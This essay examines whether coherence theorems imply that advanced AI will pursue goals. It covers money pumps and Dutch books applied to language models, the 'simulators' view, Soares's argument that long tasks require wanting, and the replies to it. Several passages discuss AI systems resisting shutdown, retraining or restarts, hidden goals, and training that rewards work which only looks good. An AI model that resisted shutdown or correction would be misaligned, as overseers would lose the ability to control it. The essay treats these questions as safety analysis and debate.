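He finds the same gap in the common warning that a slightly wrong utility function would lead to catastrophe. If a function gives 1 to some histories and 0 to others, and mistakenly gives 1 to a history in which he needlessly stubs his toe, it is slightly wrong, but the result is a sore toe, not a catastrophe. The warning makes sense for errors about something broad, such as whether people care that their experiences reflect reality, but a function about such things already describes a goal.

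### Restricting what counts as an outcome

An obvious fix is to forbid utility functions over whole histories. Yudkowsky's examples concern where someone is or how much fruit they hold, and he evidently wasn't thinking of functions that reward an exact sequence of twitches. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, Richard Ngo (2019) examined whether this restriction saves the argument.

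Ngo points out that the axioms concern an agent's preferences at a single time. The outcomes are mutually exclusive, and once one has happened, the agent's preferences among the others may change. Someone who has just won a million dollars may care less about the next prize without being inconsistent. Predictions about AI, however, concern what a system does over a long period, so applying the axioms to them requires deciding how to extend the axioms over time.

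He considers two ways of doing so. We can treat outcomes as world-states, which are snapshots of the universe, and require the agent always to choose the action that leads to the best state, counting the value of what it can expect to do from there. Or we can treat them as world-trajectories, which are complete courses of events. Suppose an agent pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. If outcomes are trajectories, it may have wanted a round trip. If they are states, and it could have stayed where it was, it has paid $150 to end up where it started.

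Even the second verdict relies on an assumption about money. If the agent started with $150 and we describe each state by city and cash, it chose San Jose with $100 over San Francisco with $150, then Berkeley with $50, then San Francisco with nothing. These are four different states, and an agent that liked having less money would make the same choices. The choices are circular only if we assume that the agent prefers San Francisco with $150 to San Francisco with nothing.

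Ngo raises a similar difficulty. The traveller never returns to exactly the same state, because it is now older, has new memories and may be sunburnt. People ignore such details when they judge whether someone is being inconsistent, but no axiom prevents an agent from caring about them a great deal. Preferences over world-states also can't express some ordinary goals. An author might want someone to read their book every year for the next thousand years, and no snapshot of the world would show whether this had happened, since the records of earlier readers might be lost or forged.

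The restriction therefore requires people to choose which features make two situations count as the same. Ngo concluded that it would be better to stop using formal coherence to predict real behaviour and to speak instead of goal-directedness, which is openly a matter of judgment. He later lost confidence in his two definitions but stood by the general argument.

A commenter suggested a less arbitrary list, which would count two histories as the same outcome if no process that shapes AI systems is likely to distinguish them. One random series of twitches would then be the same outcome as another, so no utility function could reward only the series that occurred. This removes the most contrived functions. But the robot still maximizes a function that gives 1 to the class containing its history and 0 to every other class, so the restriction has to be combined with some assumption about which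 preferences systems are likely to have.

### Favouring simple utility functions

One such assumption is that simple utility functions are more likely than complicated ones. A robot that maximized how much it twitched would have a simple function and could be dangerous, since it would guard its power supply and try not to break down. The robot with the random number generator does neither, so a function that fits its behaviour has to specify when it breaks down as well as how it twitches.

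Ronny Fernandez, replying to Shah in 2019, proposed that a system seems goal-directed to us if our best way of predicting it is to model it as an expected-utility maximizer. We could predict the twitching robot with a program that prints "it twitches again" over and over. A program that modeled the whole world, calculated the consequences of every possible twitch and picked the one that maximized the robot's peculiar utility function would be much longer and no more accurate. With a chess program, however, asking which move would help it win is an easier way to predict its next move than working through its source code on paper.

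Shah objected that many people's best model of their laptop is that it pursues some goal, yet they are right not to worry that it will take over the world. This is a good objection to a test based on what an observer finds convenient. But Fernandez also offered a version based on the length of the shortest program that predicts the system. That length doesn't depend on how much a person knows about laptops, although it does depend to a limited extent on the choice of programming language. This version is hard to apply in practice, because to compare the programs we have to know how the system behaves in a wide range of situations, and by then we may already know whether it resists being switched off.

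Simplicity also has to be a fact about the systems that developers build. A preference for simple machines doesn't exclude the twitching robot, which is very easy to build. The assumption that the machine has a simple goal does exclude it. Shah accepts that the argument works on that assumption, but he thinks anyone who makes it has assumed goal-directedness from the start.

### Asking what the system would have done

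A system's counterfactual behaviour, meaning what it would have done in other circumstances, is more informative than a single history of what it did. Suppose a robot always presses the left of two buttons, which opens the door to its charger. We rewire the buttons so that the right one opens the door, and let the robot see the change. If it now presses the right button, wanting to reach the charger explains both choices, while a liking for left buttons explains only the first.

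We can also ask how the system would choose if the same outcomes came with different probabilities, and its answers can contradict each other. If it would choose as people do in the Allais paradox, no utility function over the prizes fits all its choices. To conclude this, we again have to decide that a million dollars is the same outcome in both questions, which someone who cares about the regret of passing up a certain win might deny.

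In a later discussion of his post, Shah accepted that the claim is no longer vacuous once we specify counterfactual behaviour. His critic gave the example of an *E. coli* bacterium swimming in search of food with limited energy. Coherence theorems would give non-trivial predictions about how it should use that energy, and those predictions could be wrong. Shah agreed that the extra assumptions are often obvious for a particular system. He objected to the abstract argument, in which we know only that some future system will be intelligent. That doesn't tell us what the system would do if we rewired the buttons. To find out, we have to test the system or have a theory of what its training produces.

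### A pressure toward goals

Coherence arguments might still make goal-directed behaviour more likely without guaranteeing it. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, grants that any behaviour could be coherent, but argues that a system's coherence depends on whether its actions fit the preferences and beliefs it actually has, not merely on whether an observer can find a utility function to fit its behaviour. If its actions don't fit, the system may have a reason to change, and its behaviour is likely to change as a result.

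Grace imagines an assistant program that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and finally accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week and can't attend the classes. The program may have wanted exactly this sequence of events. But if it wants its owner to have a good membership and more money, and weighs the two inconsistently from one offer to the next, it is wasting money by its own standards.

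She uses two parked cars to explain how preferences can differ from behaviour. The couple in one car are happy to sit there. In the other, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give in. Both cars are stationary, but we expect the second to drive off once the couple settle their argument.

Grace describes three ways incoherence could lead to change. An agent could correct itself, its makers or a selection process could correct it, or more coherent competitors could displace it. She suspects these changes would usually make a system pursue goals more effectively. If an agent is indifferent to trading a red ball for anything between ten and fifteen blue ones, correction is more likely to leave it with a fixed rate of twelve than with a strong preference for some intricate sequence of trades. The fixed rate wastes less, which lets the agent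 put more effort toward one outcome. A company that cycles through three chief executives with different priorities wastes effort similarly, because each reverses some of what the last one did.

Grace presents these as guesses about which changes are likely. She also points out that humans still choose inconsistently in the Allais paradox after hundreds of thousands of years, so the pressure toward coherence can't be overwhelming.

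One of the conditions Grace listed for AI Impacts two weeks later is that the prospect of loss must make the system want to become coherent. This condition is not trivial, because an agent that loses money through a series of trades, each of which it liked, could conclude that losing money is good.

An agent's makers can have a reason to change it even when the agent has no reason to change itself. Suppose an agent values a red ball at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and ten on every other day. Its preferences are consistent, so it has no internal reason to change them. But suppose its owner refuses to pay $13 for a red ball, and the agent then buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday. Their choices are inconsistent only when taken together, but the owner now has a reason to change the agent.

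Shah replied in the comments under Grace's post that he had been attacking a different argument. It starts from a superintelligent agent, infers that the agent must be rational and so satisfy the axioms, concludes that it maximizes expected utility, and then predicts that it will seek power and kill everyone. The argument never establishes that the agent cares about anything. Grace responded by distinguishing an agent that weakly has goals, meaning it has some drive toward something at least sometimes, from one that pursues outcomes consistently and effectively. Coherence pressure could turn the first kind into the second. Shah agreed that this made sense, though neither claimed to know how strong the effect is.

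They were left with the question of why an intelligent system should have even weak goals. Shah thought it plausible that superintelligent expert systems, which answer questions in a specialist field, would not care about things, and he doubted that the language model GPT-3 cared about things. Another commenter, Rob Bensinger, suggested that some of the confusion came from Shah's title, which then used "imply". People often use that word for evidence that makes something more likely, so Bensinger proposed "entail", which the title now uses.

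Ngo's objection was more basic. He didn't think anyone knew what it means for a real agent to be an expected-utility maximizer in Grace's sense. She had appealed to preferences inside the agent, but her footnote on what makes something a preference referred to its tendency to produce certain actions across a range of circumstances. He took this to be another behavioural definition, open to the same criticism as before.

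Ngo compared utility to health points in computer games, where characters die when their points reach zero. We could prove theorems about health points in a class of games, and people do die if they suffer enough damage, but it doesn't follow that people have health points. Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, replied that a proof that doctors should ration treatment using something like health points would be a great advance, even if it left "damage" undefined. Ngo agreed that such a score could help doctors set priorities, but thought it would be a poor guide for someone designing an artificial liver, who has to understand cells and tissues. He thought designing AI systems was more like designing livers.

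Grace's example of the parked cars shows that two systems can behave alike now and differently later because of their internal differences. But we can recognize the conflict in the second car because its parts are people, whose wishes we know how to identify. Preferences are harder to find in a machine, and until someone finds them we can't tell whether they conflict.

### What a testable claim must specify

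A testable claim about a system's preferences must specify which outcomes the system cares about, what it wants more of, and across which situations its preferences should stay the same. For example, someone might claim that a warehouse robot cares only about how many parcels it delivers by closing time and how much battery charge it has left, and prefers more of each. Suppose that on one shift it uses 10% of its charge to deliver one extra parcel but turns down another that would have used only 5%, although it knew about both. It could have delivered just as many parcels and kept more charge, so the claim is false. If the claim had also allowed the robot to care about the exact route it took, we could never have shown that it was false.

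A robot could pass that test and still have no goals beyond the end of its shift. To find out how far its goals extend, we would have to block its usual route, offer it power it doesn't need for today's parcels, or tell it that someone will switch it off at closing time, and see whether we could predict its behavior from the same preferences. We would have to make the predictions beforehand, because we can always find a utility function that fits the results afterward.

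Anyone who claims that pressure makes a system coherent also has to identify what corrects its inconsistencies. One commenter on Shah's post argued that reinforcement learning does, because training that scores later outcomes will penalize strategies that go around in circles. This would be a reason to expect a system to care about outcomes, but it comes from how developers train the system, not from the axioms. If the commenter is right, inconsistencies that make the robot lose parcels should become rarer as training continues, while harmless ones might remain. To measure this, we would also have to know whose choices to record, which is easy with a warehouse robot but harder with a language model.

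## Which part of a language model could be a utility maximizer?

To test whether someone can exploit a system, we have to know whose choices to record. Suppose a company uses a language model to buy its office supplies. At least four things could count as the buyer: the trained network, the character its instructions tell it to play (a thrifty purchasing manager), a single rollout from a request for paper to an order, or the whole system, including the scaffold, stored notes and access to a bank account.

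| Candidate | Its options | What it could prefer | What it could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network as a text predictor | Probabilities for the next token | More accurate predictions | Accuracy |
| The character | Whatever the manager could say or do | Whatever the prompt and conversation suggest | Things the manager values, such as money |
| A single rollout | Every action open to it before the run ends | The result it is working toward | Time, budget or the result itself |
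| Model plus scaffold | Every action in all of its runs | Whatever its code, instructions and model together favor | The company's money |

### The network as a text predictor

Text prediction training adjusts the network's parameters, θ, to reduce its average loss over N tokens of text:

L(θ) = −(1/N) · Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and p_θ is the probability the network gives it based on the preceding tokens. The loss is zero if the network gives every correct token a probability of 1, and grows without limit as the probability of a correct token approaches zero.

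The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, imagines a network that reads "long explanations of AI are" and gives a probability of 0.4 to "dull" and 0.3 each to "fascinating" and "irrelevant". Suppose the three words follow with these same frequencies in real text. The network's expected loss is then −0.4·log 0.4 − 0.6·log 0.3, or about 1.09. If it raised "dull" to 0.8 and lowered the others to 0.1, its expected loss would rise to about 1.47, because it would do much worse in the 60% of cases where another word comes next. In general, if the true frequencies are q and the network predicts p, its expected loss exceeds the lowest possible value by Σ q·log(q/p). This excess is zero only when p equals q, so the network minimizes its expected loss by giving accurate probabilities.

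This objective does not favor any outcome in the world. *We Shouldn't Expect AI to Ever be Fully Rational* points out that a language model that learns chess from records of games gets the same reward whether the player it imitates wins or loses. If players blunder in 30% of positions like the current one, the best prediction gives the blunder a 30% probability, even if the network contains enough information to find the winning move. By contrast, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo got a higher reward for winning than for losing.

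A text predictor has nothing to trade, so nobody can run a money pump on it. If we call it a maximizer of predictive accuracy, its utility function concerns only its next output. A Dutch book against its predictions of text would also fail, because for any one prompt, the network's next-token probabilities add up to one by construction, which makes its probabilities for longer continuations consistent too. But forecasts about the world come from answers to many different prompts, and the construction doesn't guarantee that those answers agree.

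### Goldstein's case that language models are exploitable in principle

Goldstein argues that no amount of further training or computing power would make language models rational. He assumes that a model turns token probabilities into text either by always choosing the most likely answer (greedy selection) or by drawing an answer at random according to the probabilities. He also assumes that the probabilities are semantically coherent, meaning that a model's answers to related questions reflect a single view of the facts. For example, "yes" must be as likely in reply to "is A true?" as "no" is in reply to "is A not true?" He argues that a model can be exploited even if its token probabilities are coherent in this way.

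Suppose someone asks a model to choose between actions A, B and C, two at a time, in separate conversations. The model's probabilities reflect uncertainty about which ranking to express.

| Ranking | Probability | A or B? | B or C? | A or C? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ≻ B ≻ C | 0.4 | A | B | A |
| B ≻ C ≻ A | 0.2 | B | B | C |
| C ≻ A ≻ B | 0.2 | A | C | C |
| C ≻ B ≻ A | 0.2 | B | C | C |
| *Likeliest answer* | | A (0.6) | B (0.6) | C (0.6) |

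Greedy selection chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. If the model would also pay a little for each swap, someone can run the circular money pump on it. The majority answers are circular even though every ranking in the table is consistent, just as a committee of consistent voters can vote in a circle. If the model draws its answers at random, two different rankings are enough to sometimes produce circular choices.

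Goldstein constructs a Dutch book similarly. Suppose A and B can't both happen, and the model is uncertain among three estimates of their chances:

- A 30% and B 40%, with probability 0.4
- A 10% and B 20%, with probability 0.3
- A 20% and B 10%, with probability 0.3

Greedy selection gives 30% for A and 40% for B. But it gives only 30% for "A or B", because two of the estimates add up to 30% and together they are more likely than the one that adds up to 70%. At these prices the model would buy a $100 bet on A for $30 and one on B for $40, and sell a $100 bet on "A or B" for $30, losing $40 whatever happens. A person with the same uncertainty would average the estimates and get 21% for A, 25% for B and 46% for "A or B", which are consistent.

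Goldstein concludes that choosing the most likely text is a different kind of task from choosing the most valuable action. He is right that probabilities and expected values follow different rules. When A and B can't both happen, the probability of "A or B" is the sum of their probabilities, while its expected value is a weighted average of the expected values of A and B. But a model's probability of choosing an option could still rise with the option's value.

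For example, suppose a model gives A, B and C weights of 4, 2 and 1, and divides its probability between any two options in proportion to their weights. It chooses A over B with probability 2/3, B over C with probability 2/3, and A over C with probability 4/5. Some probability distribution over the six possible rankings gives exactly these numbers, so the model satisfies Goldstein's assumption. Yet under greedy selection, where the model always picks the more probable option, its choices follow the order A, B, C and nobody can money-pump it. Uncertainty over many rankings therefore does not guarantee a cycle. If the model instead draws its answers at random, independent answers to the three pairs will form a cycle about 18% of the time.

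Economists have long used choice rules of this kind, and Goldstein mentions them in a footnote without pursuing them. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) applies one to language models, with a parameter that sets how strongly probability concentrates on the tokens with the highest utility. Random cycles become rarer as more of the probability falls on the best option.

Goldstein expects the probabilities to stay spread out because human text varies, and a model that was always certain would predict it badly. He considers later training irrelevant because the model still produces text from token probabilities. But his reason for expecting uncertainty applies only to text prediction. Reinforcement learning rewards successful answers instead of matching the variation in human text, so it can push nearly all the probability onto one option.

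Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models, with reasoning turned off, which of two moral violations was worse, and measured the token probabilities of the answers directly. Each model faced 12 sets of comparisons, which differed in how severe the violations were and which came first. In 36 of the 60 sets, the more likely answers fit a single ranking. Only 13 sets fit any mixture of rankings, which is the structure Goldstein assumes. The choices were often inconsistent, but mostly not in the way his example describes. Swapping the order of the two violations changed the ranking, or the pattern of inconsistencies, in 26 of 30 cases.

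### Models that reason before choosing

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. The model then reads this reasoning as it produces the answer, which can greatly change how likely each answer is. Suppose a model must choose between a guaranteed $5 and a 10% chance of $100. Once it has written that the gamble has an expected value of $10 and that it should choose the larger amount, "gamble" becomes by far the most likely next word, even though the network is still continuing text.

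Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested models on the axioms of completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, and found that models satisfied them more often when they reasoned first. With reasoning turned on, the small model Qwen3-4B switched sharply from a guaranteed payment to a gamble at about the point where their expected values were equal. So token probabilities can track expected value, at least when the question states the amounts and chances. But even with reasoning on, the model's attitude to risk depended on the prompt, and it almost never gambled when told to express fear.

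Reasoning also doesn't remove inconsistencies between separate conversations. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) showed 15 models a stock's returns over the past 60 days and asked for the probabilities of various returns the next day, putting each question in a new conversation. They calculated the largest profit that someone betting against the answers could guarantee. In one case, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighboring ranges of returns but 0.8167 to the two ranges combined. Someone who bought a third of a bet on each range and sold a third of a bet on the combination would make about 1.1 cents per dollar staked, whatever the stock did.

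The most coherent model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, lost about 0.2 cents per dollar on average in this way, while the least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2, lost about 20 cents. When GPT-OSS-120B got all 14 questions in one prompt, the guaranteed profit fell almost to what rounding alone could produce.

This agrees with Goldstein's view that inconsistency arises when a model answers related questions separately. It fits his explanation less well, because GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer on all five attempts for 95% of the questions, even though the researchers had set it to sample its outputs at random. The main problem was therefore that the model's stable answers to individual questions were inconsistent with each other, not that its answers varied randomly.

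Extended reasoning doesn't reliably prevent inconsistency either. *Revealed Rationality* (Isaiah Andrews, 2026) cites work by Daniel Paleka and colleagues that found substantial inconsistencies between related forecasts even in models that used it. Separate conversations can reach compatible results when the question contains everything a model needs to calculate the answer, but when the model has to make a judgment, its answer may change with the framing of the question. Goldstein's argument therefore describes a common weakness of models that answer without access to their earlier answers, but it doesn't show that every system built from next-token prediction must have that weakness.

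### The character

The 2022 essay *Simulators*, published under the name Janus, popularized the idea that goals belong to the characters in a base model's text and not to the base model itself. It compares the model to the laws of physics and the characters to things that exist under those laws. A villain in a story may want to rule the world even though the network that writes his lines has no such aim. In 2023, Murray Shanahan and colleagues similarly described a chat model as a role-playing device that takes on different characters in different contexts.

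Goldstein uses their account to answer his own argument, suggesting that each conversation might create its own agent. The model rereads the whole conversation before each reply, so it can make new answers fit earlier ones. If it has said that A is 30% likely and B is 40% likely, and that they can't both happen, it can work out that "A or B" is 70% likely. If it has chosen option A over B and B over C, it can keep A when someone offers C, even if it would have taken C in a new conversation. Thornley's rule for avoiding money pumps requires an agent to remember what it has turned down, and the conversation provides that memory.

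A money pump can therefore fail against a character in one conversation but succeed if the exploiter starts a new conversation for every trade. Whether this counts as exploiting one agent depends on whether the same character appears in each conversation. Suppose the thrifty purchasing manager sells a desk for $100, and in another conversation a character who loves elegant offices buys it back for $150. Neither character has acted against their own preferences. A dealer who buys from one person and sells to another at a higher price hasn't shown that either of them is irrational. But if both characters spend the company's money, the company has lost $50.

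Andrews (2026) applies the same idea to measurement. He recommends assigning a model one role for each batch of questions and testing its consistency within that role, because it is unclear why a model's answers in different roles should agree. He also cites a 2025 experiment by Wen in which assigning models roles such as "economist" made their purchases at different prices substantially less likely to fit a single utility function.

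Goldstein also suggests that a character might resist a restart to protect its goals, much as the chess robot resisted changes to its utility function. If the character's preferences developed over a long conversation, it couldn't expect them to reappear in a new one, even though the same network would produce the next character too. But this gives it a reason to resist only if it cares about what happens after the conversation ends, and being consistent within the conversation doesn't imply that it does.

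### The rollout and the system around it

A character can appear in millions of rollouts, as the default assistant in a chat product does. When a model writes both sides of a negotiation, one rollout contains several characters. The rollout matters separately from the character because reinforcement learning on long tasks scores complete rollouts. If the purchasing model orders the wrong paper, cancels it and pays a fee before ordering the right paper, it may get a lower score, and training will then make this kind of sequence less common.

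A seller could try to run a money pump during a rollout by making a series of offers. The model might notice this from the record of earlier trades. But in a very long rollout, the record may be too long for the model to read at once, so the scaffold has to shorten it or store part of it elsewhere. The model might then lose track of a trade it needs to remember.

The scaffold can make the whole system more coherent than the model inside it. A few lines of ordinary code could record past trades and block any trade that would return the company to an earlier position with less money. The three-swap pump would then fail even if the model accepted every swap. This limits Goldstein's suggestion that people could use money pumps to take resources away from AI systems that turned against them. It might work on a model that receives each offer in a new conversation, but not on a system that records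 its trades and checks new offers against them.

A scaffold can also make the system less coherent. If two copies of the model have different instructions but share a bank account, a dealer could trade between them and profit on every round. The loss is clear because the company whose account it is can compare the balance before and after the trades.

A developer could even build a utility maximizer around a model that isn't one. *Contra “Strong Coherence”* (DragonGod, 2023) argues that intelligent systems are unlikely to choose every action by maximizing a single fixed utility function, and that their values are better understood as influences that vary with context. A commenter replied that someone could always put such a mind inside a loop that evaluates plans, though this would be somewhat inefficient. The purchasing scaffold, for example, could ask the model for ten plans and estimates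 of each plan's cost and delivery time, score the plans with a fixed formula, and carry out the best one. The formula, written in the scaffold's code, would be the system's utility function, and the network would only supply plans and estimates. The system would still make mistakes if the estimates were inconsistent.

### Coherent minds and coherent processes

Writers on the forum LessWrong have debated whether more capable AI would have more coherent weights or only more coherent rollouts. The writer who began the exchange doubted that making a network more capable would make its weights coherent. People who want to become more capable earn money, study and make powerful friends, while people who want to become more coherent work out what they really want. People and language models also acquire a tangle of habits long before they can examine them. The writer found it more plausible that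 a rollout aimed at some goal would tend toward coherence, even if the weights did not.

One reason to expect this, given by a commenter, is that the need for coherence comes from tasks rather than from minds. Completing a task that takes thousands of actions in several fields requires directing them all at the same result. The longer and more varied the task, the more the process that completes it will resemble an agent with that result as its goal.

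The commenter also expected a sufficiently capable mind to become coherent as a whole, because its long-term drives would control its short-term ones and bargain with each other. This resembles Wentworth and Lorell's argument about committees. The original writer accepted the argument about tasks but not its extension to whole minds. The writer thought that data and environment shape a mind more than its existing drives do, and that they may reward short-term behavior or punish single-minded ambition.

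They also disagreed about how existing models behave. The original writer observed that models generally try to follow their instructions and don't look for more tasks, which something that liked completing tasks would do. A researcher replied that tests on OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had found preferences that extended beyond the current run and that neither instruction-following nor confusion could fully explain. If so, treating each rollout as a new agent leaves out something that the trained network contributes to all of them.

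Participants in this debate used "coherence" for at least three different properties:

- *Preference coherence* is the degree to which a system's choices satisfy the axioms of expected-utility theory. Money pumps and Dutch books test for it.
- *Persistence within a task* means working toward one result throughout a single run.
- *Stable goals across contexts* means pursuing the same ends whatever the prompt, task or assigned role.

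A system can work persistently on each task without having stable goals. Suppose someone asks a coding agent on Monday to move a website to a new payment provider. The agent works for six hours, trying another approach whenever a test fails, until it finishes. On Tuesday, someone asks the same agent to move the website back. It tries just as hard to undo Monday's work and makes no attempt to protect it. Its preferences may not be coherent either. On Monday it might have paid $5 to save one minute and then refused to pay $1 to save ten, although nothing relevant had changed.

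Evidence that models can finish longer tasks is therefore evidence of persistence, not of stable goals. The difference would matter less if a single run lasted for months. A sufficiently persistent agent that had to keep a factory operating for a year could have a reason to prevent its own shutdown on any day of that year, even if none of its goals carried over to its next task.

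## Did non-agentic language models count against the argument, or only delay it?

By 2023, language models could write working programs and hold a conversation on almost any subject, but they showed little sign of having goals. Critics asked when the people who had expected AI systems to be agents would change their minds. The question was fair because Omohundro had thought that an AI system's starting design hardly mattered. If capability brings goals regardless of design, a capable system without goals is evidence against the theory.

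Defenders of the argument answered that they had never expected non-agentic language models to have goals, and that goals would appear once AI could handle longer and harder tasks. On this view, language models only delayed when the argument would apply. But someone could say the same after any disappointing result, so we need to know whether anyone predicted the delay and what evidence could show that the defenders were wrong.

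### Long tasks and wanting

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and a longtime colleague of Yudkowsky, gave one such answer in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). He noted that the AI systems of the time were bad at "long-horizon" tasks, such as large engineering projects or a long series of novels with foreshadowing, and that they didn't seem to want much. He claimed that these were more or less the same fact.

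Soares uses "want" in a behaviourist sense, in which a system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but we might say it of one that spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, even if we knew nothing about its mechanism.

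Long tasks in the real world run into unforeseen obstacles. A system that picks a new target at every obstacle won't reach the one it started with, so a system that succeeds must keep finding new routes to the same result. Soares therefore expected systems with weak wants to do poorly at long tasks, and expected their wants to strengthen as their performance improved. He wrote that success at such tasks without stronger wants would be a contradiction, or at least extremely surprising.

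He added, with less argument, that a system needn't want what its developers trained it to achieve. Early humans wanted good meals, warm nights and admiring friends, and these wants led them to have more descendants. Their descendants still want these things, but they also invented birth control. If a system becomes very good at getting around obstacles while pursuing the wrong target, it would treat people who try to switch it off as another obstacle.

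Soares allowed that a chess program wants to win to some degree, since it reaches checkmate however its opponent moves. One commenter replied that the program does nothing to stop you from flipping over the board. Either the program wants to win, and wanting reveals little about how a system behaves in the real world, or it doesn't, and a system can plan far ahead without wanting anything. Omohundro's chess robot differs from an ordinary chess program because it also deals with obstacles off the board, such as its own off switch. Soares's argument is therefore most convincing for tasks with varied and unpredictable obstacles, and the length of a task alone matters less.

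A later reviewer of the post agreed with its main point and noted that models' failure to pursue long-term goals by themselves reassures people who worry about AI but frustrates people who want AI to run companies, who are working to change it. The reviewer also gave three reasons why their success needn't lead to disaster. A system might prioritize acting with integrity over finishing its task. It might be persistent without turning against people. Or developers could keep people involved in decisions instead of building such systems.

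### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied under the post that a system could reliably tell people which action would produce the most X on average without wanting X. We can test whether it wants X by asking it the same question about Y. If it answers just as well, it has a general ability to predict the effects of actions, and the goal came from the question.

Christiano thought the absence of wanting in AI systems was some evidence against Soares's view, because the systems were already doing longer and longer tasks. If they couldn't do long tasks at all, the view would predict no wanting, and its defenders would have no reason to change their minds. He asked Soares to name a task that AI could not do until it wanted things. He suspected that the answer would be something like going to the Moon, and that Soares would still be writing such posts after AI had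 made research ten times faster.

Kokotajlo asked why Soares's definition of wanting wasn't enough for arguments about danger. Christiano's answer has four steps:

1. Language models in agent scaffolds already keep working toward a target when they meet obstacles, so by Soares's definition they already want things.
2. Whoever writes the prompt controls what they want in this sense, and can change it by writing a different prompt.
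3. Arguments about danger depend on people being unable to control what an AI system wants, or to test for it.
4. "A system that completes a long task wanted to complete it" therefore uses "want" in a different sense from "a system that wants something will undermine your safety measures". The danger doesn't follow from putting the two together.

A coding agent that moves a website on Monday and moves it back on Tuesday wants both results in Soares's sense. It persists within each task, but the danger Christiano has in mind requires something closer to goals that stay the same across contexts, or at least a goal that people can't replace during a run.

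Christiano expected a system that earns high reward in many different situations to be especially likely to want reward, or something that reliably accompanies it. He thought this tendency would grow with competence in general and had no special connection to long tasks. If so, each new language model would provide some evidence about the tendency.

Another commenter described how a system could complete long projects without caring about their results. Suppose a person reviews an AI's work on a six-month project one hour at a time, rating how well its actions seem to serve the project. Training on these ratings favours actions that look good to the reviewer, which may be very different from those most likely to succeed after six months. The AI would resemble a short-sighted employee whose manager cares about the long term. It might be less effective than a system trained on final results,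 but the commenter didn't think anyone had shown that the difference must be large.

The same commenter thought the language model agents of 2023 posed little risk of hidden goals, because people had written their prompts and scaffolds and could read their intermediate steps. This reasoning would no longer hold if most of the agents' ability came from extensive reinforcement learning.

### Kokotajlo's defence

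Kokotajlo defended Soares by treating wanting as a matter of degree. A suitable prompt, training on human preferences and a scaffold each move a language model further along the scale, and he expected later systems to go further. He replied to the original charge that he hadn't expected language models to be agents. He expected agents to come later and already saw progress toward them.

He also objected to defining "want" so that it covers only goals people can't see or control. He preferred to establish first that long tasks require wanting, and then ask how visible and controllable the wants will be. He thought the outlook would be fairly good if people could keep reading an AI system's honest reasoning as the system reached human level and went beyond it.

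This defends the first half of Soares's argument, but that half no longer gives much reason for alarm without a separate argument about control. Kokotajlo also declined to endorse the claim that capability without wanting would be extremely surprising. Christiano said he would rather show people language model agents achieving goals and warn that these agents would become more competent. Kokotajlo replied that this was almost exactly what he already told people.

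### Could an oracle do the work?

Several commenters proposed an oracle, a system that only answers questions. It might explain how to design a fusion power plant, obtain the materials and manage the construction without wanting the plant to exist. It can't alter its training data to suit any future goals while it is learning to predict, so one commenter saw no reason why training would produce such goals.

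Another commenter replied by quoting Soares's earlier remark that the world is too unpredictable for a complete plan. For a research project with 20 experiments, each with ten possible results, a plan made in advance would need to cover 10²⁰ sequences of results, whereas a scientist who reads each result as it arrives makes only 20 decisions. An oracle asked for the whole plan would have to give up, recommend running some other reasoner during the project, or ask to see the results as they come in. People would still have to make that other reasoner safe, and an oracle that sees the results and chooses every step itself is no safer for being called an oracle.

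But a person could ask the oracle for the best next step after every result. Together they could complete the project even if the oracle cared only about giving a good answer each time, or about nothing. Companies similarly finish long projects, although few of their employees may care about the final result. A critic replied that employees do want to satisfy their bosses, who want to satisfy theirs. The commenter who made the comparison accepted this but doubted that anyone in the chain needed to want anything long-term.

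The oracle objection is a good reply to the claim that a system can't do long tasks without wanting things, but a weaker reply to a forecast about what developers will build. Waiting for a person to approve every step is slow, so developers have a reason to let the system act by itself. One commenter pointed out that the whole system could then become dangerous even if no network inside it had its own goals.

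### Davis's dialogue

*Alignment Implications of LLM Successes* (Davis, 2023) is a short play about this dispute, in which the pessimist Doomimir and the optimist Simplicia argue about OpenAI's GPT-4. Simplicia has told the model that she needs to shut it down to adjust its goals, and it has agreed. Doomimir calls this role-play, because the model would claim to be a cat just as readily if its instructions changed. But when Simplicia told it to be an obsessive pizza chef, it objected to her turning off the oven for a week, so it seemed to understand why an agent with a goal would resist interference. It still obeyed when she told it to be obedient. She thinks models could become much smarter before this changes.

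Doomimir asks her to imagine people capturing an intelligent alien and forcing it to act in a play. The alien can learn to deliver an obedient character's lines perfectly, but this doesn't show whether it plans to rebel after the performance.

Simplicia accepts that the theorems give some reason to expect a utility function in "the superintelligence at the end of time", and that simple obedience should therefore fail at some point. She wants to know when, under what conditions and in what kinds of system, and she is right that the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms can't be used to work this out. The theorems don't cover training or task length, so anyone who claims that language models only delayed the argument needs a separate theory of what ends the delay. Soares proposes one in his post, in which success at long tasks comes with having goals.

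One commenter on *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes* objected that the actress metaphor confuses a superintelligence with a superintelligent agent. The metaphor assumes that GPT-4 contains someone with goals of her own. If she never misbehaves, a pessimist can conclude that she is still too stupid or too incoherent, so good behaviour never counts against the assumption. Another commenter criticized Simplicia's evidence. A user who types "I need to shut you down" hasn't tried to shut anything down, and the model's agreement is only more text. A real attempt might involve pressing the button that clears the conversation.

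A third commenter rephrased the pessimist's claim as a choice between an AI system that resists shutdown and one that doesn't robustly achieve its goals. People could choose the second. That is easy for an office assistant, which can be allowed to leave a report unfinished when someone switches it off, but harder for an army that wants robots its enemies can't disable.

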